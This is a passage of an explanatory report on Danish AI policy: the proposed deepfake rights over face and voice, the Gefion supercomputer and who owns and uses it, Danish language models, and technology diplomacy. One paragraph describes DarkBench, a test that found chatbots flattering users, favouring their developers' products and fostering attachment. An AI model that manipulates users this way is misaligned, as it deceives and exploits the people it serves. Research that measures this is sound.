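The ministry chose to extend protection for 50 years after death to spare relatives and protect the historical record. It rejected permanent protection as too great a restriction on expression. Section 73a does not specify who can consent on behalf of the dead, whereas section 65a applies the Copyright Act's inheritance rules. A documentary maker who wanted to recreate the voice of a politician who died in 2000 would seem to need consent until the end of 2050, without knowing who could give it.

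A court could order the removal of an imitation from the platform or other medium where it appears, normally at the infringer's expense. Performers could also claim reasonable payment for the use and compensation for further losses and non-material damage. For most people, removal would be the main benefit, because anyone who isn't a performer would depend on the general rules on damages, and someone who appears in a false but harmless video may have no financial loss to claim.

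### From upload to removal

The ministry presents the new rights primarily as a way to use the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU regulation that requires online platforms to handle notices of illegal content. The DSA mostly relies on other EU and national laws to define what is illegal. Section 73a would add realistic imitations without consent to what counts as illegal content in Denmark.

Suppose a fraudster uses pictures from a dentist's website to make a video in which she recommends a worthless investment. The fraudster breaches section 73a by uploading the video to a public page, though not by making it. The dentist reports it through the form that the DSA requires the platform to provide. She gives the link, her name and email address, and a statement that she is acting in good faith. To explain why the video is illegal, she can simply say that it is a realistic imitation of her and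 that she did not agree to it. Without section 73a, she would have to argue that it amounts to identity theft, defamation or a breach of the GDPR, which a moderator may find harder to assess.

The platform then has to decide whether to remove the content. It is not normally liable for what its users upload, but it can become liable if it knows that something is illegal and leaves it up. A notice establishes that knowledge only if a careful platform could tell that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. The dentist's notice probably meets that standard, but a notice about a video that might be satire often would not, because the platform would have to weigh free expression against possible harm. The procedure is therefore likely to work better against investment fraud than against the political imitations that the ministry regards as a danger to democracy.

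If the platform removes the video, it must normally give the uploader its reasons, and the uploader can complain. If the platform refuses, the dentist can also complain, turn to an independent dispute body or go to court. The DSA sets no general deadline in hours, and it bars member states from requiring platforms to monitor everything users post. Stampe told B.T. that people had misused the politician Karsten Hønge in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland. Someone in his position might have to report many copies separately.

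Performers would be better protected against repeat uploads. Danish law already makes large sharing services responsible for copyright-protected material that users upload, unless the services have made serious efforts to get permission and to keep out works that rights holders have identified. These rules come from Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The draft extends them to section 65a, and the ministry acknowledges that this extension goes further than the directive requires. A singer could therefore ask a platform to keep a cloned song from reappearing, while the dentist would have to send a new notice each time.

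The rules would also apply only in Denmark, and content that platforms take down may remain visible from abroad, according to the Ministry of Culture's *Værn mod deling af digitale efterligninger af personlige kendetegn* (2025), the text of the June agreement. A platform could comply by hiding a video from users in Denmark while people in Sweden or Germany continue to watch it. Platforms may delete an investment scam everywhere, because it will often break their own rules or other countries' laws too. A fake that is only humiliating is more likely to stay online outside Denmark. The law would not apply in the Faroe Islands, and it would apply in Greenland only if a royal decree extended it there.

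### Satire, labels, cartoons and lookalikes

Someone once turned a picture from Stampe's profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She told B.T. that she found this a violation even if the video ends with the word "satire" or is on a satirical page, but her bill would not necessarily help her.

The exception covers imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of those in power or of society. It does not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, such as their life, health, privacy, reputation or property. Whether an imitation is labelled is relevant to both points but not decisive.

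If a fake video shows a finance minister announcing that Danes must pay their taxes in liquorice, the satire exception should apply however good the imitation is. It probably should not apply if the fake minister calmly advises people to empty their bank accounts and the word "satire" appears only in the last frame. The ministry gives a similar example of an imitation of a well-known person urging the public to make large financial transactions. Another is a fake police chief who encourages vigilante justice. The joke should be clear from both the picture and the sound, because many people watch videos on mute. It makes no difference whether the publisher knew the content was dangerous misinformation. Politicians have to tolerate more than private individuals, but not a false accusation of a crime that viewers are likely to believe.

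If a clear label says that AI made a video, viewers may not confuse it with reality. The ministry's notes are not entirely consistent on the effect of such a label. In one place the ministry assumes that a clearly labelled imitation will normally fall outside section 73a, and in another it assumes only that the label reduces the risk of confusion. A small label that disappears after two seconds would presumably not be enough.

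The Dutch law professor Dirk Visser considers labels an inadequate remedy. In Leiden University's *Copyright over your own face and voice* (2025), he gives the example of a film that uses a deepfake of a famous actor and says so in a closing notice. The film-maker is still using the actor's face and voice without permission. This is a good objection to relying on the AI Act's labelling duty, but the Danish draft has a gap here too. Section 73a depends on confusion, so a film with a clear label throughout might escape it. The actor could still object to commercial use under the older Danish principles.

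The ministry says the draft does not cover a drawn or painted portrait, even a good likeness, because nobody would take it for a recording of the person. The same applies to a depiction of someone with neon-green skin and pink eyes, or of a figure in a recognisable fantasy world. But adding discreet fangs or elf ears to an otherwise realistic face may not be enough to avoid confusion.

The ministry considers a live tribute band that dresses and sings like a famous group to be outside section 65a, because its performance is not digital. A chance lookalike is the hardest of these cases. Suppose an advertising agency asks an image generator for "a friendly nurse" and gets a face that closely resembles a real nurse in Aalborg. The agency did not intend to copy anyone, but the draft does not require intent. The agency's best argument is that a coincidental resemblance is not an imitation of anyone.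 The nurse could reply that viewers will still confuse the two faces, and that the generator may have learned from her pictures. The ministry's notes do not resolve this. It would be reasonable to require the nurse to show more than a resemblance, since the agency could hardly have asked for consent from someone it did not know about.

### Objections to the bill

In Wolters Kluwer's *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands: Right idea, wrong legal framework*, Bernt Hugenholtz, a Dutch copyright professor, supports action against deepfakes but not the legal form it has taken. The Folketing's culture committee took up the criticism in October 2025. In *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025), it asked the minister to explain the apparent paradox of using copyright, which traditionally helps creative works circulate through licences and payment, to stop people sharing imitations.

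In the notes to the draft, the ministry argues that the rules belong in the Copyright Act because the protection for everyone is closely related to that for performers, and because the Act already regulates much of the material people use to make imitations. This is convincing for section 65a, but less so for section 73a, which protects people who have never performed anything.

Legal scholars also worry that the bill makes identity something to trade. The ministry has tried to limit this by excluding section 73a from collective licensing, because personal characteristics are so closely linked to the person, and by allowing people to withdraw consent. But it also writes that people can transfer the consent and the right to later use of an imitation by agreement. A young actor with little bargaining power could sign away more than they realise. Consent must be specific, which offers some protection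 against very broad contracts, though a court would have to decide how much.

The think tank Justitia has criticised the uncertain position of satire and the lack of a definition of misinformation. The notes to the notified draft do define misinformation, as untrue, misleading or erroneous information that could lead to danger or harm. But much satire is deliberately untrue, so its protection depends mostly on the requirement of a specific and serious danger. The government argues that the ban is compatible with freedom of expression because it covers only imitations that people could mistake for reality. It acknowledges that the European Court of Human Rights does not appear to have ruled directly on such a ban.

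Stampe told B.T. that drawing the line would be difficult and that the courts would have to do it. But platforms will usually decide first. A platform risks liability if it leaves up an illegal imitation but loses little if it takes down a lawful joke, so it has an incentive to remove too much. The DSA's complaint system reduces this problem only for people who are willing to use it.

Under a separate exception, news organisations may show an imitation already in circulation when this is necessary to report on current events, but not merely to illustrate or enliven a story. The publishers' association Danske Medier recognised the aims behind both new rights in its consultation response, *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret* (2025).

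The games industry's objection concerns the EU's internal market, because a company that sells the same game in every member state might have to change a character, or obtain consent, for Denmark alone. The exemption for fantasy worlds helps a game about dragons but not a realistic football game. Online services pose another legal difficulty, because EU law makes them subject mainly to the law of the country where they are established. Copyright and related rights are exempt from that principle, but the ministry's view that section 73a creates neither makes it harder to rely on this exemption.

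Some critics question whether Denmark needs new rights at all, a debate Karttunen also describes. Existing law covers most sexual, fraudulent, defamatory and commercial imitations. The bill adds a simple rule for cases that fall between these categories and lets people make a shorter argument in a notice. This is a real improvement for someone dealing with a platform alone, but a smaller one than the idea of owning one's face suggests.

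### The campaign for an EU rule

From the start, Denmark wanted other countries to adopt the idea. An EU-wide right would largely solve the problem of videos staying visible abroad. Heise's *Denmark wants to strengthen personal rights against deepfakes* reported in 2025 that the government, with Jakob Engel-Schmidt as culture minister, planned an initiative on deepfakes during its EU presidency.

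The idea has attracted attention, but by December 2026 it had not led to a general EU right over one's face and voice. Karttunen's briefing, published just after the presidency ended, found support for stronger action against harmful deepfakes but no agreement on the legal framework. The Netherlands has a similar proposal, from the member of parliament Rosemarijn Dral, but it can't really be credited to Denmark. Visser (2026), in *The Dutch and Danish proposals for legislation on deepfakes*, traces it to an article from October 2024, months before the Danish parties reached their agreement.

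## Computing power, research and technology diplomacy

Danish law can set conditions for how people use AI, but most of the chips and models come from abroad. Technological sovereignty means control over the hardware, data and skills that AI needs. No small country has complete control, so a practical test is what Denmark could still do if a foreign supplier or its government stopped cooperating. Denmark does well on data because its registers cover the whole population and remain under Danish law. It is weak on hardware, and its main response is a supercomputer called Gefion.

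### Gefion and its owners

King Frederik and Jensen Huang, the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, switched Gefion on in October 2024. It started with 1,528 H100 chips, according to Nvidia's *Denmark Launches Leading Sovereign AI Supercomputer to Solve Scientific Challenges*. These are GPUs, which perform many calculations in parallel and suit AI better than ordinary processors. Denmark previously had no supercomputer built around GPUs, and according to PharmTech (2024), consultations had identified the shortage of computing power as a major obstacle for Danish AI researchers.

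The Danish Centre for AI Innovation (DCAI), a limited company, owns and runs the machine. Its founders were the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, and the state's Export and Investment Fund (EIFO). DCAI gave the initial contributions as about 600 million kroner from the foundation and 100 million from EIFO. In November 2026 the IT company Netcompany joined them in a new round of about 500 million kroner, on terms reported in EconoTimes' *Netcompany Agrees to Invest DKK 325 Million in Gefion Operator* (2026):

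| Owner | Share at launch | Share after the 2026 round | Initial money | New money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | 85% | 52.6% | About DKK 600m | Undisclosed |
| EIFO | 15% | 23.7% | DKK 100m | DKK 150m |
| Netcompany | None | 23.7% | None | DKK 325m |

The known amounts leave roughly 25 million kroner for the foundation's new contribution. The round valued DCAI at 875 million kroner before the new investment. At that valuation, 150 million kroner would not have raised EIFO's stake from 15 to 23.7 per cent, so the state's share had probably grown before the round.

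The foundation still has a majority, so the state does not control Gefion, although it is a national supercomputer in that it serves the country. If all shares carry equal votes, the foundation can win ordinary votes alone but needs support from other owners to change the company's articles, which normally requires two-thirds of the votes under Danish company law. EIFO could block such a change only together with Netcompany, unless the owners have agreed otherwise.

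Netcompany both partly owns DCAI and uses its supercomputer. Elkjær (2026), in *Netcompany skyder 325 mio. kr. i dansk supercomputer*, describes Netcompany as Denmark's largest IT company. It can nominate one of DCAI's four directors and plans to supply the software that manages access to Gefion. Its AI platform for public authorities runs on Gefion, according to DCAI's *Denmark leads the way in sovereign AI*. A rival IT company that wants to sell AI to a municipality may therefore have to rent capacity from a business that Netcompany partly owns. Public rules on who gets capacity first would reduce this problem.

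### New chips and a falling rank

DCAI expanded Gefion in August 2026. Computerworld's *Den danske supercomputer Gefion genopstår i ny version* (2026) reported that the new part has 16 servers with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips each, 128 in all, and that the focus is now on generative AI and large open-source models. The new chips would bring the total to 1,656, but DCAI's *An AI supercomputer for Innovation at scale* gives "more than 1,540" for both types. That figure may date from before the expansion was complete.

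The expansion can't bring Gefion's capacity level with that of several of the large American AI companies, although Computerworld reported that it would. Elon Musk's xAI opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, some 65 times as many as Gefion had, and American companies have built much larger sites since.

TOP500's *Gefion* shows the Danish machine falling in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, from 21st place in November 2024 to 29th in June 2025 and 34th in November 2025. Its measured speed stayed at 66.59 petaflops, or about 6.7 × 10^16 operations per second, but other machines overtook it. The ranking is an imperfect guide to AI capacity, because it uses more precise arithmetic than AI training needs and many companies never submit their machines.

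In October, Computerworld's *Investerer kvart milliard kroner i dansk supercomputer* (2026) reported that DCAI was spending another 250 million kroner on hardware and preparing to hire. The November round followed three weeks later. DCAI's chair, Nana Bule, said that Gefion was close to full capacity, and EIFO's chief executive, Peder Lundquist, expected Danish demand for AI capacity to grow at least sixfold within five years. Lundquist's fund stands to benefit if he is right, but Gefion's near-full use is better evidence of demand than his forecast.

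### How large a model could Gefion train?

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 per cent of that speed is a reasonable assumption. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds:

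1,528 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 operations

Gefion would therefore need a little over six months to reach the threshold if it had no other customers. Digitalisation World's *The Novo Nordisk Foundation chooses Eviden to build “Gefion” in Denmark* gives a much higher speed of 6 exaflops, or about 4 × 10^15 operations per second for each chip. That figure assumes 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but roughly double the speed. The remaining factor of two matches Nvidia's peak figure for calculations that can skip many zeros, which training seldom can. A team that trained successfully with 8-bit numbers might finish in a little over three months.

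The 128 new chips would add about a fifth to the total computing power if each is two and a half times as fast as an H100. They would shorten the six months to about five if engineers could make the two types of chip work well together on one model.

So Denmark could, in principle, train a model that the AI Act presumes to carry systemic risk, but it could not keep up with the leading companies this way. The largest training runs of 2025 used several times 10^26 operations, and a run of 5 × 10^26 would take the original Gefion about 26 years. Gefion is better suited to adapting existing models, training specialised ones and running models for users. DCAI's turn towards open-source models is consistent with these uses, and its partners say that demand is moving from training to use.

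### Who gets access

Researchers, companies and public authorities can all use Gefion, but it is not free. At a hypothetical price of 15 kroner per chip per hour, using eight chips for two weeks would cost about 40,000 kroner. That is little for a drug company but a problem for a doctoral student whose grant has no money for computing. The six-month run above would cost more than 100 million kroner.

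DCAI acknowledges that many researchers are not used to budgeting for computing. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has responded with grants for computing time, aimed at research projects that already have the ideas, data and people they need. Businesses and authorities can also get access to Gefion through the telecoms company TDC Erhverv, which according to DCAI adds advice, data connections and security. This may suit a municipality without its own specialists.

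The clearest published result from Gefion is in weather forecasting. DCAI's *DMI to use Gefion supercomputer in multi-year agreement* reports that the Danish Meteorological Institute trained AI models on Gefion that predicted temperature and wind almost as accurately as its long-standing model. They ran in minutes instead of hours, so forecasts could be updated more often. Accuracy on temperature and wind is little evidence of how well the models predict cloudbursts. The institute thought the pilot good enough to sign an agreement for several years.

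Novo Nordisk also has a multi-year agreement to use Gefion to process large datasets in its search for new drugs. DCAI presented this as a way to transform drug development, but the agreement is not evidence that it will, and new drugs take many years to test.

### Sovereign on whose chips?

Ministers have made sovereignty a main argument for the investment. In B.T.'s *Investering i supercomputer skal udbrede sikker AI* (2026), the business minister, Martin Lidegaard, calls Gefion an investment in Europe's digital sovereignty and ability to compete. Euronews' *Denmark wants its AI supercomputer to power new businesses and jobs* (2026) also reports the hope that public institutions will be able to use AI securely.

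The case is strongest for data. Pernille Hoffmann, Nordic head of the data-centre company Digital Realty, told doi.dk that customers who do not want their data to leave Denmark can use Gefion. A hospital region that wants to train a model on patient records can keep them in the country and deal with a Danish operator. DCAI has also passed an independent privacy audit and the first stage of certification under a security standard. These are useful assurances, but an American cloud company can obtain the same certificates, and DCAI differs from such a company in which governments can put pressure on it.

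Nadia Carlsten, then DCAI's chief executive, said in a statement on PR Newswire that Gefion's new storage system "eliminates this tradeoff entirely", meaning the choice between the power of the large cloud companies and control over one's data. This goes too far, because much of Gefion depends on American suppliers:

| Part of Gefion | Supplier | What Denmark controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and network | Nvidia, United States | The equipment already installed, but not new deliveries |
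| AI software | Mostly Nvidia | Customers' own programs and the choice of open models |
| Storage software | WEKA, United States | The stored data and who may read it |
| Building, power and cooling | Digital Realty, United States | The location, which is subject to Danish law |
| Installation | Eviden, France | Daily operation by DCAI |

American law allows US authorities to demand data that a US company controls, even if it is stored abroad. Digital Realty provides Gefion's building and electricity and should not normally control what is on its tenant's disks, so its nationality matters less for access to data than for keeping Gefion running. If the US stopped chip exports to Denmark, Gefion would keep running, but DCAI could not replace or expand it with Nvidia's products and might also lose support and software updates.

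Such a restriction has some precedent. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries. Denmark was one of 18 close partners exempt from the caps, while Poland and Portugal were not. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. It has also put heavy pressure on Denmark over Greenland, so Denmark could not fully rely on an exemption that depends on US goodwill.

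No European country makes chips that could replace Nvidia's, so the realistic alternative to Gefion is to rent the same chips from an American cloud company. Gefion is better for sensitive data because it lets Denmark control where the data is kept and who operates the machine, though Denmark still depends on foreign hardware.

Dependence on one foundation raises a different problem. According to Fortune (2024), the Novo Nordisk Foundation typically awards 5 billion kroner a year in grants and awarded 9.1 billion in 2023, so it could afford the initial 600 million. The state would have found that money harder to replace. In a presentation to physicists, Bache (2024) listed pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, health care, the green transition and quantum computing as the fields for research collaboration. These are sensible priorities for Denmark, but they are also the foundation's. The foundation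 owns most of DCAI, pays for some researchers' time on the machine and controls one of the large customers. A historian who wants to analyse Danish court records has fewer places to seek support than a biologist.

The foundation and EIFO are also jointly funding a quantum computer, which the Danish Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs' *Massive Quantum Investment Secures Denmark the World's Largest and Strongest Quantum Computer* (2025) announced in July 2025. Two American companies, Microsoft and Atom Computing, supply the technology, so this project also combines Danish money with foreign hardware.

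Denmark can develop skills more easily than it can make chips, but skilled people can leave. DCAI announced that Carlsten was stepping down after the company's launch and early growth. In the summer of 2026, a headline in Computerworld's *Supercomputer* section reported that the next chief executive was also leaving, for another job in European AI.

### The Pioneer Centre and research on society

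The Pioneer Centre for AI is Denmark's main effort to bring AI researchers together. The Danish National Research Foundation set it up in 2021 with the Carlsberg, Lundbeck, Novo Nordisk and Villum foundations, which together committed more than 300 million kroner over up to 13 years. The University of Copenhagen hosts the centre, and four other universities take part. Its head, Serge Belongie, came from Cornell University and works on computer vision. Other groups at the centre study subjects such as language, automated fact-checking and how to explain a model's output.

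Long-term funding lets researchers take on questions that a three-year grant would not cover, and makes it easier to recruit from abroad. Denmark does not get exclusive control of the results, because the researchers publish openly and a doctoral student trained in Copenhagen can take a job in London or San Francisco. But the country keeps the ability to judge AI systems built by others, which authorities also need when they buy or supervise AI.

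The National Centre for AI in Society (CAISA) works more directly with Denmark's strongest asset, the register data on the whole population that Statistics Denmark holds for research. The University of Copenhagen announced 45 million kroner for a collaboration with Statistics Denmark on responsible AI and the infrastructure for studying it (*CAISA receives large-scale funding for collaboration on infrastructure and research*, 2025). Foreign companies cannot easily obtain similar data, but data this complete also need strict access rules.

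### Danish language models

Only about six million people write Danish, and it makes up well under one per cent of the web text that developers commonly use to train language models. Large models still write it fluently, because they transfer much of what they learn from English and other languages, but they can get details wrong. A model may answer a question about sick pay in good Danish but with rules from another country, or translate the Danish *eventuelt*, which means "possibly", as "eventually". Software that divides text into pieces for the model also tends to split Danish words into more pieces than English ones, so the same content takes longer and costs more to process in Danish.

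Researchers therefore need Danish text that they may legally use. The Danish Gigaword Corpus, from 2021, contains about a billion words and was made free to download. Danish Dynaword, a newer collection from the research project Danish Foundation Models, accepts only openly licensed text and grows as people contribute. Open licensing lets people check what a model has learned from, and companies can use the data without fear of a copyright claim. However, most recent novels and newspaper articles are missing, so legal and official language can be overrepresented.

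EU copyright law lets research organisations analyse works they can lawfully access, while others may do so only if the rights holder has not objected. If a university trains a model on newspapers under the research exception and a start-up then wants to sell a service built on it, the training may have been lawful, but it is less certain that the exception covers the commercial use. Danish publishers negotiate collectively with technology companies and want to be paid. Open licences avoid this dispute, and the government's strategic initiative of December 2024 has supported the collection of text.

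Most Danish models are adaptations of foreign ones. Researchers at the IT University of Copenhagen built SnakModel, released in 2024, from the version of Meta's Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They trained it further on 13.6 billion Danish words and then on Danish instructions. It did better on Danish tests than other models of the same size built on Llama 2, which is good evidence that training on extra Danish text helps.

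In 2025, large general models from American companies led the Danish ranking of EuroEval, well ahead of small Danish models. EuroEval tests models on tasks such as reading comprehension, grammar and general knowledge. It began as ScandEval, and its developer works at Denmark's Alexandra Institute. The American models have far more parameters and training data, which matters more for most users than a higher share of Danish text.

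An authority that wants the best answers would normally choose a general model. But it can run a Danish model on its own machines, examine the training data and keep the model if a supplier changes its terms. It could also run a large foreign open model on Gefion, which would perform better than a Danish one, but the authority would know less about its training data. Danish text is valuable whichever model the authority chooses, because developers can also use it to test or improve foreign models.

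### A small AI safety community

Few people in Denmark work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The best-known organisation with Danish roots is Apart Research, a non-profit that Esben Kran co-founded in 2022. It runs short research competitions, often over a weekend, in which participants around the world try out ideas on AI safety. It then helps promising teams develop their work into papers.

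One result is DarkBench, a 2025 test of whether chatbots manipulate their users. It has 660 prompts covering six manipulative patterns, including flattery, favouring the developer's own products and encouraging users to see the chatbot as a friend. Kran and colleagues tested 14 models and found such patterns in about half of the conversations. Other language models judged the answers, so the figure depends partly on how well they recognise manipulation. It also doesn't measure how often chatbots break the law, because the AI Act's ban on manipulation is much narrower.

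Apart depends on grants and donations, and in 2025 it appealed publicly for money to continue its work. Its model is a cheap way to find talent, but weekend projects rarely produce reliable findings without months of further work. Søren Elverlin has run an online reading group on AI safety from Copenhagen for years, and the university cities have student groups. University research on explaining and testing models overlaps with alignment, though many of the researchers would not call it that.

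### An ambassador to technology companies

In 2017 Denmark became the first country to appoint a tech ambassador, with an office in Silicon Valley. The foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, reasoned that the largest technology companies affect Danes as much as many states do, so Denmark should have diplomatic relations with them too. The ambassador meets companies, reports home on new technology and works with other governments on common positions.

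Casper Klynge was the first to hold the post and left in 2020 to lead Microsoft's government relations in Europe. The move showed that Microsoft valued his experience, but it also raised a question about conflicts of interest when diplomats may later work for the companies they negotiate with. Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard took over the same year. She has argued that democratic governments should help shape AI instead of leaving its direction to a few companies, and that those companies must accept responsibility for their effects on society.

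Technology diplomacy differs from ordinary diplomacy in that companies do not sign treaties. They could also do without the small Danish market more easily than Denmark could do without them. If a company refuses to explain how its chatbot treats Danish children, the ambassador can ask for a meeting, while the European Commission can open a case and impose a fine. Supporters reply that early contact gives Denmark information before a conflict gets that far, and that a small country has more influence in Brussels if it knows the technology well.

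Evidence that the tech ambassador has achieved results is mostly indirect. Other countries have created similar posts, and the EU opened an office in San Francisco in 2022, though it had its own reasons. In 2021 Denmark launched Tech for Democracy, which brought governments, companies and civil society together around voluntary commitments. Examples of companies changing an AI product at the ambassador's request are much harder to find. Despite having the post, Denmark was not among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, although the EU also signed it.
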